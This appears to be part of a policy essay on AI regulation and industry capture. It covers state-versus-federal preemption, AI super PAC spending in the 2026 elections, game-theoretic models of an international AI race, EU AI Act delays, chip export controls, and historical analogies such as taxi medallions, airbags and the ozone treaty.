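### What happened to taxi licences

The taxi trade went through a similar fight earlier. In 1937 New York City limited the number of taxis to about 13,500 and required each to have a licence called a medallion. The number was nearly the same 75 years later, though far more people wanted rides. Many drivers had to rent a medallion because they didn't own one, so much of the extra income that the limit created went to medallion owners.

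A protection like this is hard to remove because its value ends up in the price of the licence. If a medallion brings in an extra $50,000 a year and investors want a return of 5%, it will sell for

$50,000 / 0.05 = $1 million

A driver who pays that price earns only an ordinary return, since the previous owner has already taken the gain. But if the city lifts the limit, he loses the whole $1 million. The economist Gordon Tullock called this the "transitional gains trap" in 1975. Medallion prices in New York did pass $1 million. Then Uber and Lyft put tens of thousands of cars without medallions on the streets, and by 2018 some medallions sold for less than $200,000. Hundreds of owners went bankrupt, many of them immigrant drivers who had borrowed to buy their medallions.

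Peter Cohen and colleagues estimated in 2016 that passengers in four American cities got $2.9 billion more in value from Uber's basic service in one year than they paid for it. One of the researchers worked for Uber, but the study used a careful method, comparing how many people accepted slightly different prices for otherwise similar rides. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey found in 2018 that taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% in cities that Uber entered, though the number of taxi jobs did not fall.

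The effect on safety is less clear. John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi found that traffic deaths rose by about 3% after ride-hailing arrived in a city, possibly because there were more cars on the road. Using detailed data from Uber, Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis found that ride-hailing cut traffic deaths by 4%, largely by keeping drunk people from driving.

The limit on taxis probably cost passengers more than it gave drivers. But the drivers who had just bought medallions had broken no rule, and they lost money because of the change. The city did not arrange large-scale debt relief until 2021. An AI law that protects a trade should avoid creating anything that people can buy and sell, because each new buyer will have a good reason to fight reform.

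### The workers' reply

Workers answer that these rules protect the public as well as their jobs. In July 2013 a train with a one-person crew rolled away and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Unions often cite the disaster, though Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented it. Supporters of the Illinois law pointed to chatbots that had given dangerous advice to people in distress.

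The safety argument has to be tested trade by trade. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles of driving, its driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Requiring a driver in those cars would be hard to justify on safety grounds, but the figures are weak evidence about heavy trucks. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, people who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist, and trained researchers monitored the conversations, so it is better evidence for allowing supervised use than for allowing any chatbot to call itself a therapist.

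Workers also argue that they should share the gains from automation. In 1960, the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast accepted machines it had resisted for years, and in return employers paid about $29 million into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The Hollywood writers' contract of 2023 similarly lets studios use AI, but not to reduce a writer's credit or pay.

Deals of this kind can leave both sides better off. If a driverless truck saves its owner $60,000 a year and costs a driver $30,000 a year in lost income, the owner could pay the driver $40,000 a year and still keep $20,000. A rule that keeps the driver in the cab would waste that gain. But the owner has no reason to pay unless the driver can prevent the switch, which is why unions want the power to block automation even when they would rather be paid to accept it. A legislature that refuses to give them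 that power could instead tax some of the gains and compensate the drivers, though taxi drivers have reason to doubt that it would.

### States against Washington

Ride-hailing companies defeated many local rules by getting states to override them. In 2016 Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a campaign to end fingerprint checks for drivers in Austin, Texas. They lost the vote and stopped operating in the city. A year later the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules and the companies came back. By then about 40 states had overridden local ride-hailing rules in some way.

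AI companies want Congress to preempt state AI laws, which means passing a federal law that overrides them. They argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow them down. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, so Trump turned to an executive order. The order, signed on 11 December 2025, told federal agencies to look for state laws that could impede AI, and his administration announced an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *GUARDRAILS Act Repeal AI Moratorium 2026* (2026). House Democrats responded with a bill to nullify the order.

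An executive order can't cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law, and there is no general federal AI law. The White House therefore still needed Congress. In March 2026 it proposed letting states keep their general laws on fraud and child protection and decide where data centres go, but barring them from regulating the development of AI, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

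In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that came close to this. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still have regulated how people sell and use a model after its release.

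The draft would have taken more from the states than it replaced. It would have overridden state laws on the development of every model, but its main federal duties would have covered only frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. It would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That law has no exemption for small developers, so it is a better example of a burdensome state rule than the safety laws that spare start-ups. Both the preemption and the requirement for outside audits would have expired after three years unless Congress acted, which would have returned the states' powers but ended the federal audits.

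Opposition came from several directions. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake". Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft a disaster that "Big Tech is celebrating". On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The think tank LawAI considered the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

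Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which moved in that direction:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| **State laws it would override** | Any law specifically on the development of AI models | New duties for developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, where these concern catastrophic risk |
| **Who must publish a safety framework** | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years |
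| **What states keep** | General laws, and rules on models after release | General laws, rules on using AI, protection of children, and rules for their own purchases |

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", but it is unclear whether this covers laws already in force. A court might read the phrase as sparing them, although the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

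In return the public would get protections that no state now provides. The largest developers would need assessments from government-licensed outside bodies. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. States would lose the power to write their own rules on these subjects, but their attorneys general could receive the assessment reports and help enforce the federal rules by suing for penalties of up to $1 million a day. This trade is reasonable as long as the federal government enforces the law.

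The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected to the remaining preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

Two past cases support the critics' caution, because in each the federal government removed the states' protection without providing an equally strong one. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and barred the states from requiring a different one. Tobacco companies later used the law as a defence when smokers sued. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted those banks from state laws against predatory lending. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that, in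 states with such laws, national banks then made more risky mortgages compared with lenders that still had to obey them.

A federal law could avoid this by setting a minimum that states may exceed, as Amodei proposed in November. Companies would still face different rules in different states, but large developers can afford to comply with them, and the state safety laws mostly exempt small ones. The case for overriding those laws is therefore weaker than the case for overriding rules that apply to everyone.

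Congress has not decided any of this. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

### Two networks of super PACs

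Both sides of the fight over state laws also spent money on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025 with about $100 million, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

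Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, the rival network, which wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit connected with the network on the condition that none of it pay for elections. Even with that condition, the gift can help campaigns indirectly, because covering a group's educational work can free other donations for campaigning. Carson, who attacked the June draft, helped found Public First, so the opposition to preemption also has wealthy backers.

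Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to punish candidates who wanted strict rules and help friendly ones in both parties. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) similarly described the AI industry as seeking a single national framework and the defeat of lawmakers who push tougher rules.

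AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. The $265 million that the industry had committed by July is larger because it covers money promised to super PACs, which may spend it outside congressional races or not at all.

### The New York primary

More than a quarter of the $79 million went to one contest, the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

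Published spending totals for the race differ. Stan's figures add up to about $23.1 million, while Sledge counted $21.3 million from federal election records for the same two networks. One count may include committees or late payments that the other leaves out, and the figure for Public First is rounded. Even if the whole difference came from overstating Public First's spending, the network would still have spent about $13.2 million, well above the amount spent against Bores.

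Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner does not oppose AI regulation either. It is hard to say whether the group's spending caused his defeat, since more outside money supported Bores than opposed him. Some voters may also have disliked seeing two groups of AI investors and executives fight over their district.

### What the November results show

The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and became much more cautious afterward. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

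The network's biggest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the other Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sam Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

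These losses are weak evidence that the money had no effect. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so many Republicans in close races would have lost regardless of who paid for their ads. Measuring the effect of money requires comparing each result with what would have happened without it. The economist Steven Levitt tried to do this in 1994 by studying House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. He found that an extra $100,000 of spending, a large sum for a House race at the time, moved the result by at most about a third of a percentage point. If Levitt's result still holds, money could decide a very close race but not overcome a strong swing towards one party.

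Wins in safe seats prove just as little, since a super PAC that backs 50 candidates who were certain to win can announce 50 victories. The money may still buy access, because the winners will remember who helped them. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that the attendees were donors.

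Election money may influence legislators more through fear of being opposed than through gratitude for support. For example, a legislator who believes that sponsoring an AI safety bill carries a 10% risk of drawing an $8 million campaign against her may decide to work on something else, and that decision won't show up in election results. Bores's defeat could discourage other legislators even if he lost for reasons unrelated to AI. The defeats in November could have the opposite effect, by showing that candidates can use the industry's support for their opponents against them. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, which it can spend on the 2028 elections.

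The losses are better evidence of what voters want. Voters who reject data centres are mostly worried about electricity bills, water and land, and they may have no opinion on audits of frontier models. Still, opposing the AI industry in 2026 carried little risk for a candidate.

### Does opinion divide by party?

Voters have not split much along party lines over AI so far. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. A Gallup survey the same year found that large majorities of both parties wanted AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. The parties differed more on whether they trusted the government to regulate AI. Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US government to do so effectively, probably partly because a Republican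 was president.

AI regulation doesn't always divide politicians by party. Republicans disagree about preemption, with Trump and Roy on opposite sides, and the FRONTIER Act has equal numbers of sponsors from each party. However, the named cosponsors of the bill to undo Trump's executive order were all Democrats.

Agreement among voters can disappear once party leaders take opposite sides. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that just under half of both Republicans and Democrats thought global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did. The scientific evidence had become stronger in the meantime, but Republican voters had heard more and more of their leaders dispute it.

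AI could go the same way. From January a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president who opposes binding rules, and each side can blame the other for whatever goes wrong. Republicans who want AI safety laws will have to support bills that their president calls a Democratic victory. Democrats who want one national standard will have to explain why they are giving Trump's agencies power over laws that Democratic states wrote.

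## The race between countries as an argument against rules

Republicans and Democrats disagree about much of AI policy, but hardly any of them want China to take the lead. Opponents of regulation therefore often argue that a country with AI rules will fall behind a country without them. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, used this argument against a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. It warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

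Whether this argument is right depends on what people mean by a race. The word can describe at least three different games, and restraint is a mistake in only some of them.

### Three games that people call a race

Suppose countries A and B each choose between restraint, which means slowing down to make AI safer, and racing. A country that races alone gains a lead worth 10 points, and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gets a lead. Racing can also cause an accident that hurts both countries. This risk lowers each country's result by an average of *h* points, whether one or both race. In the tables below, A's result comes first.

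If accidents cost nothing (*h* = 0), the game is zero-sum:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the two countries gain nothing if both hold back. Restraint can only lose.

If *h* = 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −14, 6 |
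| **A races** | 6, −14 | −4, −4 |

Each country still does better by racing no matter what the other does, so neither will hold back first. But now both end up with −4, when they could have had 0 if both had held back.

If *h* = 12, it is an assurance game:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −22, −2 |
| **A races** | −2, −22 | −12, −12 |

A now prefers restraint if it is sure that B will also hold back, because racing would do A more harm than good even if A won. But if A expects B to race, A should race too.

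Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the danger of a race to superintelligence makes it an assurance game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game.

### The facts that decide between them

If a lead is worth *W* points and accidents take away *h* points, a country that races alone gains *W* − *h*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *W* is greater than *h*, and an assurance game when *W* is less than *h*.

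The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts. Suppose each month is worth one point, so that the 10 points above stand for ten months. If the rival could catch up in three months, W would fall to 3, and with *h* = 4 the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. Leads in AI may well be short. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones. But he also fears that an authoritarian government could use a lead to gain permanent military superiority, and if a few months are enough for that, even a short lead is very valuable.

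It also matters who suffers from an accident. Software that wrongly rejects job applicants mostly harms people in the country that uses it, so that country can gain from a rule even if its rival has none. An engineered virus or an AI system that escapes human control could harm everyone.

Finally, each country needs some way to check on the other. In an assurance game of this kind, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than

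W / *h*

In the third table this ratio is 10/12, or about 83%. If a country lost 20 points in an accident, 50% would be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma the ratio is above 1, so no amount of trust is enough and the countries need inspections. With the numbers in the second table, a country no longer gains by cheating if the other has more than a 60% chance of noticing in time to race as well.

Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model, in which one country may start ahead and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a rough figure from surveys of researchers. They found that countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. When one is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard races to catch up, which is what American opponents of a pause fear. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, both countries pause without needing to trust each other. The researchers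 admit that the room for a pause looks limited today, but they expect it to grow as governments become more worried. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban.

### Europe stops the clock

On 3 July 2025, business leaders asked the European Commission to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years, including rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported that 46 executives from companies such as Airbus, ASML and Mistral made the request. They warned that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's "competitiveness in the global AI race", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission declined to offer a general delay.

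Four months later, on 19 November, the Commission changed its mind and proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also loosen data protection law. *EU: Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027* (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025) described the package as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive. The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on when supporting standards were ready, but in May 2026 negotiators agreed on fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, about five weeks before the first high-risk rules would have applied. Rules for uses such as hiring will now start 16 months late, and those for AI inside regulated products a year late.

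The European Parliament and Council justified the new dates by saying that standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, which would have made compliance much more expensive. They did not cite foreign competition as a reason for the dates.

Companies had pushed for a delay. Slaughter and May's *EU announces major digital and data simplification package* says the Commission's proposal followed intense lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration. The heads of Ericsson, SAP and Siemens pressed for looser rules before the final talks, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. Their companies and four others have since formed a permanent lobby group with direct access to the Commission's president (The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*).

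In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with what companies had asked for and found several close matches on data protection. For example, an industry association and Microsoft's German branch had both wanted a narrower definition of personal data, and the Commission proposed one. A match doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change, and these examples are weak evidence of why the AI Act's rules were late. The groups also reported that the digital industry's yearly lobbying spending in Brussels rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

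The Commission's reversal suggests the pressure had some effect. But the standards bodies missed their second deadline in August 2025, between the executives' letter and the proposal, so the Commission also had a new practical reason to delay. The executives got only part of what they wanted, because the chapter on general-purpose models kept its original dates.

The delay makes little sense as a way to win a race, because the AI Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, and postponing it spares them too. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that weaker rules will mostly strengthen Google, Microsoft and Meta, which already dominate the market. That may be too pessimistic in the case of the AI Act, because its high-risk duties could be hardest on small European firms. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much, but she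 is also disappointed with the changes, which she calls "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026).

The delay could also help established firms. A company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. The new dates give companies 12 to 16 more months to qualify for this exemption. A newcomer that enters with a similar product after that would have to comply immediately, so the delay extends the kind of advantage that old cigarettes had over e-cigarettes in America.

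### Selling chips to the rival

In the United States, supporters and opponents of limits on chip exports both say they want to win the race. The government has required licences to sell certain advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

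Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that "America must win the global AI competition". He argued that this is easiest if the world builds its AI on American technology (Huang's *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had told House members that export restrictions could leave the Chinese chipmaker Huawei with a protected home market (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Experts quoted in Chinese state media made a similar argument, predicting that tougher controls would speed up China's own alternatives (Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions*, 2026).

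Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing on 3 December, drew the opposite conclusion from the same race. "Losing this race is not an option," he said, and he wanted to block advanced chips from going to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Amodei agrees with Scott and compared the H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He thinks China makes too few chips of its own to build more powerful models than the United States.

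Each company's version of the argument suits its business. Nvidia sells chips and could make as much as $50 billion a year from AI chip sales to China, according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. Anthropic buys chips and competes with the Chinese developers who want them. But Amodei doesn't support every restriction that would help Anthropic. In his July statement, he opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models and acknowledged that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition".

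Nvidia has lobbied hard against limits on chip sales to China. In late 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China. Republicans had proposed these limits, but Nvidia blamed them on "A.I. doomers". Lawmakers left the measure out of the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) presented this as a victory for the company. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel also helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to protect the industry's sales to China. The effort cost a tiny fraction of the $50 billion a year at stake.

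This could be corrosive capture, because a restriction failed after the company it would have hurt lobbied against it. But Trump also wanted the sales, and the harm to the public depends on whether Huang or Amodei is right about the race.

Later events weaken Huang's argument. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions stopped the company from selling all the chips it had licences for. China seems willing to protect Huawei's market even when the US government allows American chips in. But Chinese developers can also get around export controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad.

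### The rival also regulates

China regulates AI, although people who say that rules would give it the lead often assume that it doesn't. Its 2023 rules on public AI services require more checks by the authorities than any American state law does. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered under them. These rules didn't prevent fast progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests.

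China's rules are weaker evidence about safety laws for frontier developers, because their main purpose is to control what chatbots say. The rules don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. Officials also softened them before adopting them. The first draft would have made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data, while the final version calls for steps to improve it. Chinese officials apparently also worry about holding back their industry.

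On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The ban would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or important infrastructure (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The controls would cover running restricted models abroad but not selling access to them online (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026).

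The proposal shows that China will limit what its own companies may sell abroad. But export controls aren't the kind of restraint shown in the three tables. A country can keep its technology from a rival and still develop it as fast as possible, so the proposal is at least as consistent with racing as with caution.

There are better signs that the two countries might cooperate. They agreed to start talks on AI after President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). Amodei thinks China might join limited safety testing to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. That looks like an assurance game, because a pandemic would hurt both countries and neither would gain much of a lead by letting its models help terrorists.

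### Do rules slow a country's industry?

Some of the best evidence that rules deter investment comes from venture capital. In a 2021 study, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after GDPR took effect. They found that the number of deals in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to the United States. The study bears more directly on the race argument than most studies of GDPR because it compares two economies that compete for the same investors. However, it covers only the first year or so, and GDPR applied to nearly every company that handles personal data. A law that covers a handful of frontier developers should deter fewer investors.

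The best evidence against this argument comes from environmental law, where people have made it for decades. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research in 2017 and found that strict rules reduced trade, jobs and productivity somewhat in the short run, mostly in industries that use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with those of other differences between countries, such as transport costs and the quality of workers. They also found that the rules led companies to invent cleaner technology, though the gains from it usually didn't cover the cost of following the rules. AI could be more sensitive to rules, since a delay of a few months matters more in a fast-moving industry than in steel.

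Other factors also seem to matter more than rules in AI. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, quoted leading Chinese AI scientists in testimony to the House. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, because it lacks computing power. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said the main bottleneck was production capacity. Neither blamed regulation in these remarks, although Chinese scientists may be reluctant to criticise their government in public. American developers have more computing power, and they have kept the lead in the first year of California's safety law, though the law is too mild to be a hard test.

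A stricter rule reduces a country's lead more if it slows the country down permanently than if it delays it once. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and a law makes them wait two months for a safety review before each release. If they keep working on the next model during the review, their lead in released models falls to four months and stays there. A law that slowed their research by 10% would shrink their lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years. Amodei's proposed wait before companies use a new model to develop the next one is closer to a permanent slowdown, because it would hold up research every time. It therefore depends more on China doing the same than an audit or a safety test does.

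## Rules that served the public, and safeguards against capture

Rival countries sometimes accept the same costly rule. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the largest manufacturer of those chemicals supported the treaty. American car safety rules also did much of what Congress had promised, although carmakers fought one of the most important rules for two decades. Both industries were rich, well organised and better informed than the government, much like AI developers today.

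### Car safety

In 1965 Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. By September Congress had given the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars, with no votes against the bill in either house.

Carmakers had more success once officials had to write the detailed rules. The government first proposed requiring airbags or other automatic protection in 1969. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained to President Nixon in the Oval Office, and his administration delayed the requirement. The Carter administration revived it and the Reagan administration cancelled it. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator had not given good reasons for the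 cancellation. The Court wrote that carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Congress ended the dispute in 1991 by requiring airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

The airbag delay is a good candidate for corrosive capture, but lobbying didn't cause the whole delay. Drivers had hated an earlier device that stopped a car from starting until they buckled up, which made politicians wary. Early airbags also killed nearly 300 people, many of them children, so some of the industry's warnings were right.

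In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) estimated that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Of 1,000 drivers who would have died in a certain kind of frontal crash in a 1960 car, an energy-absorbing steering column would have saved 121, a modern seat belt another 369, and an airbag another 129. The other 381 would still have died, so for every 381 recorded deaths of drivers with all three protections in such crashes, Kahane counted 619 lives saved.

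Regulation saved only some of these lives. The total includes equipment that carmakers installed before any rule required it, and belts work only if people wear them. Kahane also worked for the car safety regulator. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers of safer cars take more risks and that this cancels the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found little sign of this in 2003, though they also found that belt laws saved fewer lives than the regulator had claimed. But even if the rules saved only a quarter of the lives Kahane estimated, that is about 150,000 people.

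Some of the gain came from self-interested lobbying. In 1984 the government offered to drop its requirement for automatic protection if enough states made people wear seat belts. In response, carmakers paid for a campaign for state belt laws. The only abrupt improvement in vehicle safety that Kahane found over the whole period came between 1984 and 1988, when those laws got millions of people to buckle up.

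### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, but it also lobbied for delay and warned that 200,000 jobs were at risk. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise a trade association to resist them.

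DuPont had already identified some substitutes, but they cost too much to compete while CFCs were legal, so it stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s. In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. DuPont (1986) wrote that it could introduce alternatives in about five years "if the necessary incentives were provided". In September 1986 it publicly supported an international limit on CFC production.

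*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains the change partly by profit. DuPont's most widely used CFCs earned little by then, and it expected to sell the substitutes for 5 to 10 times as much with less competition. Suppose a company sells 100 million pounds of CFCs at $1 a pound and makes 5 cents on each, for a profit of $5 million. If a ban lets it sell a substitute at $6 a pound with a profit of $1.20 a pound, it will earn $40 million even if customers buy only a third as much. Customers had little reason to fight the switch to substitutes, because the chemical was a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator.

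The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve CFC production over roughly a decade. The following March, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. DuPont said it based the decision only on the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company also expected stricter American rules and preferred a treaty that bound its European rivals.

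Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that most of the work on substitutes came after the treaty, which suggests that it did not succeed only because substitutes were ready. She compared patents that mentioned 14 possible substitutes with patents on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The treaty raised the number of patents on substitutes by about 400%, or 135% with a different statistical method. The increase was gradual, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would have filed a burst of patents immediately. In explaining the treaty's success, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, gives a lot of weight to the United States' own interest in an agreement.

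The Montreal Protocol helped create the technology that made stricter limits on CFCs affordable. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. An AI law could work similarly if a modest testing requirement led companies to develop better tests, though nobody knows whether AI safety research would advance as well as chemistry did.

The treaty does not meet the two-part test for capture because it protected the public. It did resemble entry-barrier capture in some ways, since large companies helped shape it and expected to gain, while small producers, especially in poor countries, lost business. But DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed CFCs, which took some of the extra profit producers earned as CFCs grew scarce, and limited some of the substitutes because they also damaged ozone.

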